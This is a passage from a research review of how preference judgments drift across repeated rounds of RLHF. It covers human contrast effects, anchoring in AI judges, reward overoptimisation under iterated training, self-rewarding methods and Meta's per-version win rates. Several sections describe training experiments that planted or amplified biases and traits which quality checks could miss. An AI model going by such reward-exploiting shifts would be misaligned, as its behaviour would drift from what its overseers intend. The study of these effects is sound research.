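Researchers have found contrast effects in individuals as well as in share prices, which combine the decisions of many people. In a speed-dating experiment by Bhargava and Fisman, men were less likely to want to date a woman if the woman before her had been attractive, according to Kessler, Low and Shan (2022) in *Lowering the Playing Field*. Shi and Tang (2021) found contrast in *Contrast Effects and Analyst Forecasts* when the same financial analyst covered companies reporting on consecutive days, mainly among less experienced analysts.

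The largest study of individuals, *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2021), used about 29,000 interviews for a German student grant. Candidates were assigned to interviewers and time slots almost at random, and two other evaluators independently assessed each candidate, which gave a separate measure of quality. Interviewers who had just voted to admit someone were 6 percentage points less likely to vote for the next candidate, a drop of 16% relative to the average. The published version, which also covers hiring, reports a negative link between consecutive votes of up to 40%.

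Contrast is only one explanation for such a pattern. An interviewer with a quota has fewer places left after each yes. Interviewers may also adjust their standards as they learn how good the candidates are, or commit the gambler's fallacy and expect a weak candidate after a strong one.

The interview data support contrast as an explanation for at least part of the effect. Stronger candidates elsewhere in the sequence lowered a candidate's rating, even if they came later, which fits a quota or a ranking of the whole group. But the previous candidate mattered about three times as much as the average other one, which a quota would not explain. A break between the interviews weakened the effect. If the gambler's fallacy were the cause, the effect should have grown stronger after several yes votes in a row, and it did not. The previous candidate's quality still mattered when Radbruch and Schiprowski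 compared only cases with the same previous vote.

Kessler and colleagues, however, found no contrast effect from the quality of the previous résumé. They had 72 employers each rate 40 invented résumés with randomly assigned contents on a ten-point scale. An extra grade point raised a candidate's own rating by 2.17, but an extra grade point on the previous résumé changed it by only 0.01, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.25. Any contrast effect from grades was therefore at most about a ninth as large as the direct effect. The employers did give ratings 0.19 lower after a résumé with a white man's name. This drop came entirely from cases where that previous résumé was weak. The researchers attribute it to implicit bias, suggesting that employers who could not justify rating a weak white candidate highly marked down the next person instead.

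Differences between résumés may have been less striking than differences between people in a 35-minute interview. Radbruch and Schiprowski found a contrast effect only when the gap in quality was large. Successive versions of an AI model usually differ by much less, although individual answers can differ a great deal.

### Categories that widen as examples become rare

A judge's standards can also shift gradually over hundreds of items. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a constant mix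 did not shift.

The effect persisted when the researchers told participants in advance that blue dots would become rarer. A $10 prize for the most consistent participants reduced it but did not remove it, and making blue dots more common reversed it. The same pattern appeared when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed studies were unethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

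The samples were small, but others have replicated the basic result. Two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated it with colours. A preregistered study by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, also replicated it, but only when participants were not told whether their answers were right. With feedback after every dot, the effect reversed, and people called fewer ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they seldom say "blue" and loosen their definition to compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and tighten it.

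Feedback could explain why airport baggage screeners and radiologists have the opposite problem, missing more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of such search tasks, found that the shift grew roughly in proportion to the change in how common the targets were.

Another explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among those they have seen recently. When nearly all the dots are purple, a middling one is among the bluest. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor support this with later work by Levari. When he added more extreme examples of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. Albrecht and Spektor also note that the effect occurred in judgments of women's body size but not men's, so it may not be universal.

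AI models' mistakes could become rare in much the same way. A judge may ignore a vague sentence when one answer in three contains a serious error, but start counting it as an error when only one in fifty does. People who label preferences often have no correct answer to check against, so the experiments without feedback probably match their situation more closely.

### Which effects cancel in a side-by-side choice

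Some of these effects would leave a choice between two answers unchanged. Suppose that the judge's recent experience adds c_A to her impression of answer A, whose value is a, and c_B to her impression of answer B, whose value is b. In Xing's formula, with sensitivity s, this gives

log-odds of preferring A = s(a − b) + s(c_A − c_B).

If c_A and c_B are equal, the second term is zero. Suppose a judge would normally rate A at 7 and B at 6, but a run of excellent answers makes her mark everything down by 1. She now rates them 6 and 5 but still prefers A by the same margin. Like any level drift, this change would affect charts of average ratings and comparisons against fixed thresholds.

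Hartzmark and Shue's results suggest that contrast often has this simple form, since good news on the previous day lowered investors' reactions by about the same amount whether the current news was good or bad. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate that, without contrast, about 8% of interviewers would have ranked a different candidate first. But each candidate followed a different person, whereas both answers in a pair follow the same earlier pair. The interview result is therefore a concern mainly for developers who collect ratings one answer at a time and then turn them into pairs.

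Strength labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", are more vulnerable to contrast than plain choices. If a judge marks both answers down equally, the gap between them stays the same, but a strength label is an absolute rating of that gap, and contrast can shift it. After several pairs with an obvious winner, a judge may call a moderate difference slight. If this happened to Anthropic's contractors, the team that discarded their weakest preferences would have discarded different pairs, even if the contractors' choices had stayed the same.

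Contrast can also occur within a pair. If the judge reads A first and contrast pushes her impression of B away from it by a fraction k of the difference, the gap she perceives is

a − [b − k(a − b)] = (1 + k)(a − b).

Contrast multiplies the perceived difference between two answers by 1 + k, so the better answer still looks better. Anchoring on the first answer would multiply the difference by 1 − k instead. If k is the same for every pair, either effect only changes the unit of the scale. But if contrast occurs only when the difference is large, as in the interviews, the preferences would not add up. Ten comparisons between successive versions, each showing a difference of 0.20 log-odds, would still sum to 2.0, while a direct comparison of the first and last versions with k at 0.25 would give 2.5.

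An effect on only one answer does more damage. If judges had seen so much of the current version that they gave an unfamiliar style a bonus of 0.10 log-odds, a new version of exactly the same quality would win 52.5% of comparisons. If this happened in every round, 20 rounds would add up to 2.0 log-odds of apparent progress, or about 350 Elo points, with no change in quality. A direct comparison of the first and last versions would show only 0.10. The reward model could also learn to reward whatever made the answers look new.

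When judges start counting more things as errors, the effect on a comparison cancels only if both answers contain the newly counted fault. Suppose that A is more detailed than B, and judges prefer it 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If they start to treat a vague sentence in A as an error worth 0.30, the lead falls to 0.11 and A wins only 53% of the time. Nobody has shown that this happens in paired choices. Levari and colleagues asked people to classify single items, and someone whose threshold for calling a dot blue has shifted can still say which of two dots is bluer.

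Recent experience may affect comparisons too. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, participants compared the similarity of colours without categorising them, and an uneven mix of colours changed how similar they looked. That would be a change in s, which does not cancel either and distorts a chain in the way worked out earlier.

| Change in the judge | Paired choice | Single ratings | Likely drift in a reward learned from pairs |
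|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers look worse by the same amount | No effect | Both fall | None |
| Only one answer gains or loses | Changes | One changes | Criterion drift, and false progress if the newer version always gains |
| Differences look larger or smaller | Win rates move away from or towards 50% | Ratings spread out or bunch together | Scale drift |
| More things count as errors | Changes if only one answer has the new fault | Ratings fall for answers with the fault | Criterion drift |

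### People judging AI answers

Studies of people who label AI answers have found plenty of inconsistency, but little evidence about its cause. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In the public data set PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of 683 such pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed only in wording.

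These are absolute ratings, so some of the differences might cancel in a paired choice. The researchers measured the effects of repetition and wording, but did not test whether earlier items had shifted the ratings. They argue that the inconsistency is more than random noise, because less consistent people rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

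In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Drift isn't needed to explain this rate. If a judge has an 80% chance of picking a particular answer each time, she will make the same choice twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², which is exactly 68%. Choices that participants had marked as "slightly better" were especially unreliable, and the researchers left them out when they tested models.

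Averages over many judges can be much more stable than individual judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves, compared the preferences estimated from each, and found a reliability of about 0.97. This suggests that random noise had little effect on the estimates, but the test could not detect a drift that all the judges shared, because both halves would contain it.

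Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) address shared drift in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They propose that stressful working conditions could lead judges to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval. In one of their examples, 20% of judgments come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer from 50% to 53%, and collecting more judgments under the same conditions does not remove the shift. The fitted reward for the comforting answer rises by 0.12. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, training would multiply the odds of that answer by about 1.27.

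Those figures are illustrative. The paper contains no measurements of judges' states, and its evidence about working conditions comes mostly from content moderation, not preference labelling. It also suggests useful checks, including whether preferences change during a working session or jump when a new model version arrives. Such a jump would be ambiguous, though, because the answers and the judges' experience change at the same time.

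One suggested reason for the smaller Elo gaps in Anthropic's repeated measurement is that contractors had come to expect more. By the formula above, higher expectations would not have changed the gaps if they lowered contractors' opinion of every answer equally. For this explanation to hold, experience must have made contractors less sensitive to the remaining differences between answers or changed what they looked for.

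### AI judges

An AI judge that receives each pair in a fresh prompt can't show sequential contrast, because nothing from the previous pair carries over. Anchoring is possible whenever earlier scores remain in the prompt, which often happens when a system revises an answer several times.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with eight models and 20 fixed texts, which the models rated from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random previous score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings than they did without this information. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's ratings fell by 0.41, and those of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. Neither a warning to ignore the information nor a request to reason step by step reduced the shift.

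Closer tests on two of the models suggested that the exact score mattered less than the presence of the extra information, whereas in the wheel of fortune experiment the number itself moved the estimates. The models may have inferred that an earlier judge had rejected the text, which would be a reasonable guess if the score were real. The study included no high previous scores, which could have separated this explanation from anchoring. All eight models are also now well behind the best ones.

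In preference data, the current version's answer may come with its old rating while the new version's answer has none, in which case the rating's effect will not cancel out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that swapping the order of two business plans also changed the models' judgments, as did asking for judgments together instead of separately.

AI judges may not widen their categories as people do. When Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare, the network assigned ambiguous items to the common category rather than widening the rare one. But the network had learned from correct labels, so it is closer to the people in Lyu and colleagues' study who received feedback, and it was far simpler than a language model.

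For AI judges, replacing the judge may matter more than what it has recently seen. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, warns that a change in the judge's version can look like students getting better or worse. A developer who uses each newest model as both the judge and the model being judged would change both at once.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested for contrast effects between successive versions of a model, with either human or AI judges. The idea that judges become stricter as models improve rests on findings about dots, interviews and share prices, and some of those findings conflict.

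A fairly simple direct test would randomly assign people to read a batch of answers from either an old version of a model or a much newer one. Everyone would then choose between the same pairs of answers from versions in between, and also rate each answer separately. If reading the newer batch lowered the ratings but didn't change the choices, contrast would only shift the level of the ratings, which wouldn't harm a reward learned from pairs. If the choices changed too, the learned reward would depend on what judges had read beforehand. Detecting a change in the win rate from 55% to 60% with 80% probability would take about 1,500 independent judgments in each group.

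## Training experiments with repeated rounds of feedback

Human judges' standards may shift between rounds, so some researchers replace the judges with a fixed scoring model, called the "gold reward", and treat its scores as the truth. The gold reward picks the winner of each pair. The researchers fit a smaller reward model to these choices, use it to train an AI model, and then score the AI model with the gold reward. If the learned reward still drifts, changing standards can't be the cause.

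### The prediction from a single round

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and learned reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. As training went on, the learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The AI model had found answers that the learned reward overrated, a problem known as overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

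gold score = d(α − γ log d).

Here d measures how far training has moved the model, and is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained and starting models. The constant α reflects the early benefit of training, and γ reflects how quickly the learned reward becomes misleading.

Gao and colleagues ran only one round, but they worked out what the formula implies for k rounds, each with a fresh reward model and each covering a distance d/k. They assumed that α and γ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − γ log(d/k)), and the total is

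d(α − γ log d + γ log k).

Repeating the process for k rounds therefore adds γd log k to the gold score at a given distance. Going from one round to two adds 0.69γd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29γd. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the model's highest achievable gold score should grow in proportion to the number of rounds, if training also goes proportionally further. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds and called for experiments to test their assumptions.

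### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran repeated rounds of feedback in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating human feedback. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the AI model had 410 million, and the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

In each of four rounds, the latest AI model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward determined which answer was preferred. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, measuring both rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds. Both answers in a pair came from the same version of the model, so the competing answers improved from round to round, but the researchers never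 compared answers from different versions.

The researchers varied three things:

- **Comparisons:** they kept all past comparisons, kept only the latest 1,000, or drew a fixed-size sample from all rounds.
- **Reward models:** they used only the latest one, or combined all the reward models so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights.
- **AI model:** they restarted from the original model each round, continued from the latest one, or started from a point between earlier models.

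Keeping all comparisons and restarting the AI model was the most reliable combination. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the gold score at a given divergence rose, although most set-ups gained little after the third round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences if the researchers restarted the AI model, whichever comparisons they kept. Keeping all of them gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some overoptimisation remained in every set-up.

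Continuing from the latest model was much riskier. With sampled comparisons, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. With the same sampling but a restart each time, the model improved in every round. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady gains on average but could not correct the worst runs.

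These results do not settle whether Gao and colleagues' formula is right. Distances can add up only if each round starts from the model the previous round produced, and that set-up failed. But its first round ran past the peak in the gold score, and the predicted benefit depends on stopping early and refitting the reward.

### Why keeping old comparisons helped

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on data from every round had 4,000 comparisons, while those trained on the fixed-size sample or the latest round alone had 1,000. The fixed-size sample covered all four rounds but did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit of using all the data probably came from quantity rather than variety, which is also Wolf and colleagues' explanation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about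 2,000 comparisons. The models and data were different, but going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons may have crossed a similar threshold.

Variety in the comparisons may have helped too. Because training restarts each round, the AI model's answers are at first like those in the first round's comparisons, then become more like the later ones. Training the reward model on every round's comparisons gives it examples from this whole range. Wolf and colleagues found that the mismatch between learned and gold scores grew again once the AI model's answers moved beyond those in the data.

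Old comparisons can also preserve evidence that new ones no longer contain. If answers in the first round often have factual errors and answers in the fourth almost never do, pairs from the fourth round provide very little evidence about how heavily to penalise an error. A reward model fitted only to those pairs might give errors a small penalty, and the next AI model could start making them again. This would be criterion drift, even though the judge had always penalised errors equally.

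The AlpacaFarm results are less informative about the other kinds of drift. To compare two reward models in detail, Wolf and colleagues first rescaled each one's scores to mean zero and variance one. That is reasonable for testing whether the models favour the same behaviour, but it removes any level or scale drift. The measure also compares only the overall distributions of scores, so two reward models could match perfectly while giving their high scores to different answers. The gold scores are better evidence against serious criterion drift, because training on the later learned rewards produced answers that the gold reward also rated highly.

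Gao and colleagues similarly shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's average was zero, and rescaled them to fit the gold model's confidence in each choice. They had to rescale the scores because their simulated judge always picked the answer with the higher gold score, however small the difference, so its choices lacked the noise that normally sets the unit of the scale.

Plotting raw learned scores against gold scores, using the same set of answers in every round, would show all three kinds of drift. If the whole line shifted between rounds, that would be level drift. A change in its slope would be scale drift, and a change in which answers lie above or below it would be criterion drift.

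### When retraining does not correct the reward

Repeated retraining can also go wrong when the feedback is perfectly consistent. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) built a small artificial task in which the "answer" is a point in ten-dimensional space and its true value is highest at one location. Their reward model, a small neural network, learned from the exact true value of each point the system tried, without comparisons or judges. The system ran for 4,000 rounds, adding five new points each time and keeping only the latest 50, so the reward model trained only on the last ten rounds.

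The system first moved towards the best point, then drifted away from it. Gauthier and colleagues explain the drift by writing the learned reward as the true value plus an error. Training raises the sum regardless of which part grows, so the system moves towards points that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model corrects the error there, but by then the system has moved to another region where the reward model has little data. Standard training often worked much better with a larger reward model that had enough capacity to represent the true values.

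This is criterion drift with a fixed reference and a consistent judge. It fits the AlpacaFarm results quite well, since Gauthier and colleagues continued from the latest state and discarded old data, while the most reliable AlpacaFarm set-up did the opposite.

Another experiment trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds. For each prompt, an unchanged model supplied one answer for comparison. One version of the training added a correction that marks down answers the reward model seems to overrate. Excluding ties, another AI model preferred this version's answers to the standard version's in 63% of comparisons. That correction used the simulated judge's true preferences, which real developers would not have. A version that estimated the error from changes in the reward model's own scores won 55%. These figures show that the correction helped, but not that the standard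 version got worse over time.

Correcting a mistake may take several rounds, even when each round keeps the old data and restarts from the initial model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed a bias in a model's answers through five such rounds. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked answers to 2,560 new prompts, these comparisons were added to all the earlier data, and training restarted from the initial model. In the first three rounds, training quickly pushed the share of biased answers towards 100%. The share rose more slowly in the fourth round, and the fifth largely suppressed the increase. By then, pairs in which only the preferred answer was biased made up less of the data, so the data trained the reward model less strongly to favour the bias. But there was a trade-off between reducing the bias and maintaining the quality of the answers.

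### Models that supply their own pairs

Some methods don't use an outside judge. In SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), published in 2024, the preferred answer always comes from a fixed data set, such as one written by people, and the rejected answer always comes from the previous version of the model, which changes every round.

The theorem by Pukdee and colleagues described earlier shows that the best-fitting score is then the logarithm of how much more likely an answer is in the data set than from the previous version. Suppose people give a certain answer four times as often as version 1 does. Its score is ln 4, or 1.39. If version 2 gives it half as often as people do, the score falls to ln 2, or 0.69, and it reaches zero once the model matches people. The reward for the same answer shrinks from round to round although nobody's opinion of it has changed. This shrinkage is intended here, because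 the model should stop changing when it matches the data.

In self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them itself. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The new version repeats the process, so the model's answers and its scoring both change from round to round.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. They prove that the harm from starting with an unconfident model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But greater confidence doesn't make the model right. With a penalty strength of 1, the formula for the ideal trained model gives

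new probability ∝ old probability × e^(log old probability) = (old probability)².

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. Whether or not the favoured answer is correct, its odds rise from 1.5 to one to 2.25 after one round, 5.1 after two and 25.6 after three, when it appears 96% of the time. The reward difference between the two answers doubles every round, which is an extreme form of scale drift. The chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 48% to 7%, so the model has few useful pairs to learn from.

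Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, observed this kind of fading signal. They ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B and had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the trained model's internal representations of the two answers became much more alike.

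DPO learns little from such pairs because each update combines a push to make the preferred answer more likely with a push to make the rejected answer less likely, and these almost cancel when the answers are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness condition, the size of the remaining push is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' representations.

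Shen, Wang and colleagues had already found, in *AIPO* (2024), that a model's own preferred and rejected answers were much more alike than answers from other models. They suspected almost the opposite effect on training, in which DPO makes overly large updates to separate near-identical answers. Training on the model's own answers instead of existing ones also raised the average length from about 1,620 to 2,200 characters in a single round, and repeated rounds made the growth worse. As with the earlier length results, a steady preference for longer answers could explain this.

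The model in Wang and colleagues' experiment improved despite the fading signal. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with a fixed set from GPT-4, its win rate rose from 6.0% before self-rewarding training to 19.7% after four rounds. SPIN reached only 6.8% in the same tests. We would also expect the gap between preferred and rejected answers to shrink when a model already avoids most of the mistakes it can recognise. Companies' own records might show whether human judges see a similar narrowing.

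### Taking the rejected answer from an old model

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, keeps the preferred and rejected answers different by taking most rejected answers from the original model. For each prompt, the current model and the original model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the original model's lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one unless one of the current model's answers scores even lower.

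The full method adds a second step. The researchers train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and have it answer the same prompts. If its best answer scores higher than the current preferred answer, it replaces that answer. The researchers then train the current model on the improved pairs.

They also ran the method without the future model to see how much the old model contributed. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The adjusted figures correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

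| Round | Win rate, both answers from current model | Win rate, rejected answer mostly from original model | Adjusted, both from current | Adjusted, rejected mostly from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.2% | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 29.1% | 19.9% | 25.7% |

In the first round, the current model is the original model, so using an older version can't explain the small difference. It may come from choosing the worst of 14 answers instead of the worst of seven. By the fourth round the difference had grown to 9.4 percentage points, partly because of longer answers, and it was 5.8 points after adjusting for length. The older rejected answers therefore seem to matter a good deal.

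The full method reached a 29.4% win rate in two rounds, using about as much computing as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training. Its advantage varied widely between models. With Qwen2.5 7B, it had a win rate of 35.9%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary self-rewarding, but with Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 33.7% to 32.9%. The method also beat ordinary self-rewarding when a separate, unchanging judge scored the answers, so the advantage does not depend on the judge changing with the model.

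These gains seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Chen, Chen and colleagues that pairs of answers from the latest version worked slightly better than pairs comparing it with the initial model. The two experiments selected their pairs differently. One possible explanation is that a model judging its own answers makes fewer mistakes when the answers are far apart, and that this could outweigh the extra information a reliable judge gets from close pairs. Neither experiment checked the learned reward against a gold reward, so they can't show whether the choice of reference changed what the models learned to value.

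### Moving and fixed references compared directly

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of drift in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck, then ran repeated rounds of DPO on it with 40 to 160 pairs per round. The preferred answer always came from the latest version. In one set-up the rejected answer came from the original model, and in another it came from the version before the latest, so the reference moved. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the trait showed in answers to 12 test questions.

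The luck trait grew reliably with either reference. Roe and colleagues explain that DPO pushes a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones. A trait should therefore grow whenever the model supplying the preferred answers shows more of it than the model supplying the rejected ones. Two successive versions can differ enough to make a trait grow even when their trait scores are almost the same.

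Restarting each round from the original model made more difference than the choice of reference. With restarts, and with rejected answers also taken from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The exception was training with a large data set and a constant learning rate, and even then growth stopped after the second round. In the runs that continued from the latest version, the answers usually stayed coherent as the trait grew, so a general quality check could have missed the change.

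However, the experiment had no judge. It always counted the newest answer as the winner, as if users always preferred the latest version. The results therefore show how such a preference would build up over time, but not whether a moving reference distorts a reward learned from honest comparisons. The AlpacaFarm experiment did use honest comparisons, but it varied which data the researchers kept, not which versions were compared. No published experiment appears to have changed only the reference and then checked the learned reward against a gold reward.

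Such an experiment would still leave out contrast effects. A gold reward model scores each answer separately, so its choice between two answers doesn't depend on what it scored before.

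## Records from companies' repeated rounds of preference collection

Companies collect preferences from real people, so their records could show changes in human standards that a gold reward would miss. These records are hard to interpret, though, because companies change many things between rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists evaluation prompts and safety policies among them. Few companies publish results for each round, and the fullest recent record comes from Meta.

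### Meta's chat model before its launch

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of a model that plays characters users create. They built the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and the rest by March 2025. They trained each version from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model, much as in the restarts that worked best in the AlpacaFarm experiment. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. The team discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to reward those features.

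Annotators compared a new version with the last one by chatting with both at once. After each turn, the team randomly chose one of the two replies to continue the conversation from, so that the history would not favour either version. People also compared the early versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version | Win rate against previous version (people) | Win rate against previous version (reward model) | Win rate against GPT-4o (people) |
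|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 56.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 46.2% |

These figures allow a rough loop test. The five steps from version 2 to version 7 add up to 0.26 in log-odds. Version 2 trailed GPT-4o by 0.47 and version 7 trailed it by 0.15, a gain of 0.32. The two estimates roughly agree, with no sign of the fivefold inflation in Leela Zero's chart. The check is weak, though, because the team did not publish the number of comparisons, and even with 1,000 in every match, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.17. Also, OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024, after versions 2 and 3, so people must have judged those versions against it later.

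The reward model gave new versions a bigger lead than people did, with an average win rate of 56.3% compared with 51.3%. Training may have exploited errors in the reward, but a gap would appear even if it had not. Let q be the new version's win rate according to the reward model, and a the share of pairs in which the reward model agrees with a person's choice. If it is equally accurate whichever version it favours, then

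human win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(q − 0.5).

If a is 60%, a reward-model win rate of 56.3% corresponds to a human win rate of 51.3%, which matches the average Meta found. A separate experiment by the team suggests that 60% is realistic.

### Accuracy on earlier and later batches

That agreement rate is usually called the reward model's accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines it relative to a particular set of answer pairs, and warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the model being trained writes different answers. Inconsistent judging also limits accuracy. If judges pick the better answer 75% of the time, even a perfect reward model can't exceed 75% accuracy. If the answers become more alike and judges pick the better one only 60% of the time, a perfect reward model's accuracy falls to 60%.

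Lower accuracy on new batches therefore shows that the data changed, not that training distorted the reward. The reward can also drift while accuracy stays steady. Drift in the reward's level or scale doesn't affect accuracy, because it doesn't change which answer scores higher. Accuracy on new judgments also stays high if judges adopt a new criterion and the reward model learns it.

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each model had trained on all the data up to the date in its row. In each cell, the first figure is for static chats, where annotators judged the last reply in a finished conversation, and the second is for interactive chats, where they talked to the model themselves.

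| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

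The reward models were about 55–60% accurate on static chats and 50–55% accurate on interactive ones when tested on batches that came after their training data. Guessing would score 50%. Once a batch was in the training data, accuracy on it rose to over 70% for static chats and over 60% for interactive ones.

Closer pairs alone can't explain that rise, because they would limit accuracy as much after training as before. The new batches may have contained something new to learn, such as different topics, new product features or changed instructions. Or the test comparisons may have been in the reward models' training data. Nie and colleagues do not say whether they held any comparisons back from training.

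Two details make overlap a serious possibility. First, the September model's accuracy on static chats dropped by 15 points on the October batch and then stayed flat, whereas a steady drift in preferences should have lowered it further on each later batch. Second, in the separate experiment, three annotators judged every pair and the team did split the data into training and test sets. After training, reward models that scored replies one at a time matched a randomly chosen annotator in only 59–60% of test pairs, hardly better than the 59% of an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. The experiment's pairs may have been harder than those in the batches, but 72% still looks high for comparisons that a reward model had never seen.

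The December model still matched the September judgments as well as the September model did. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent. The result counts against a reversal in what judges wanted, since one set of scores can't fit both batches if judges now prefer what they used to reject. But a reward model with 70 billion parameters could memorise conflicting batches, so this argument also depends on testing with held-out comparisons. The guidelines weren't entirely consistent either, because the team changed them to discourage emojis after version 12, released in late November. The December batch may already reflect that change.

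New topics and features, changed instructions, and overlap with the training data are all consistent with this record. More closely matched response pairs could contribute to the low scores on unseen batches, and nothing rules out shifting standards.

### Live tests after the launch

After the launch, Meta tested each version on randomly chosen users for a week, while a control group kept the current version. "Breadth" measures how regularly people used the chat, and "depth" measures how much they used it if they used it at all. The table shows the results alongside the reward model's win rates on two sets of prompts, one from users and one from Meta's internal testers.

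| Version | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
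| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

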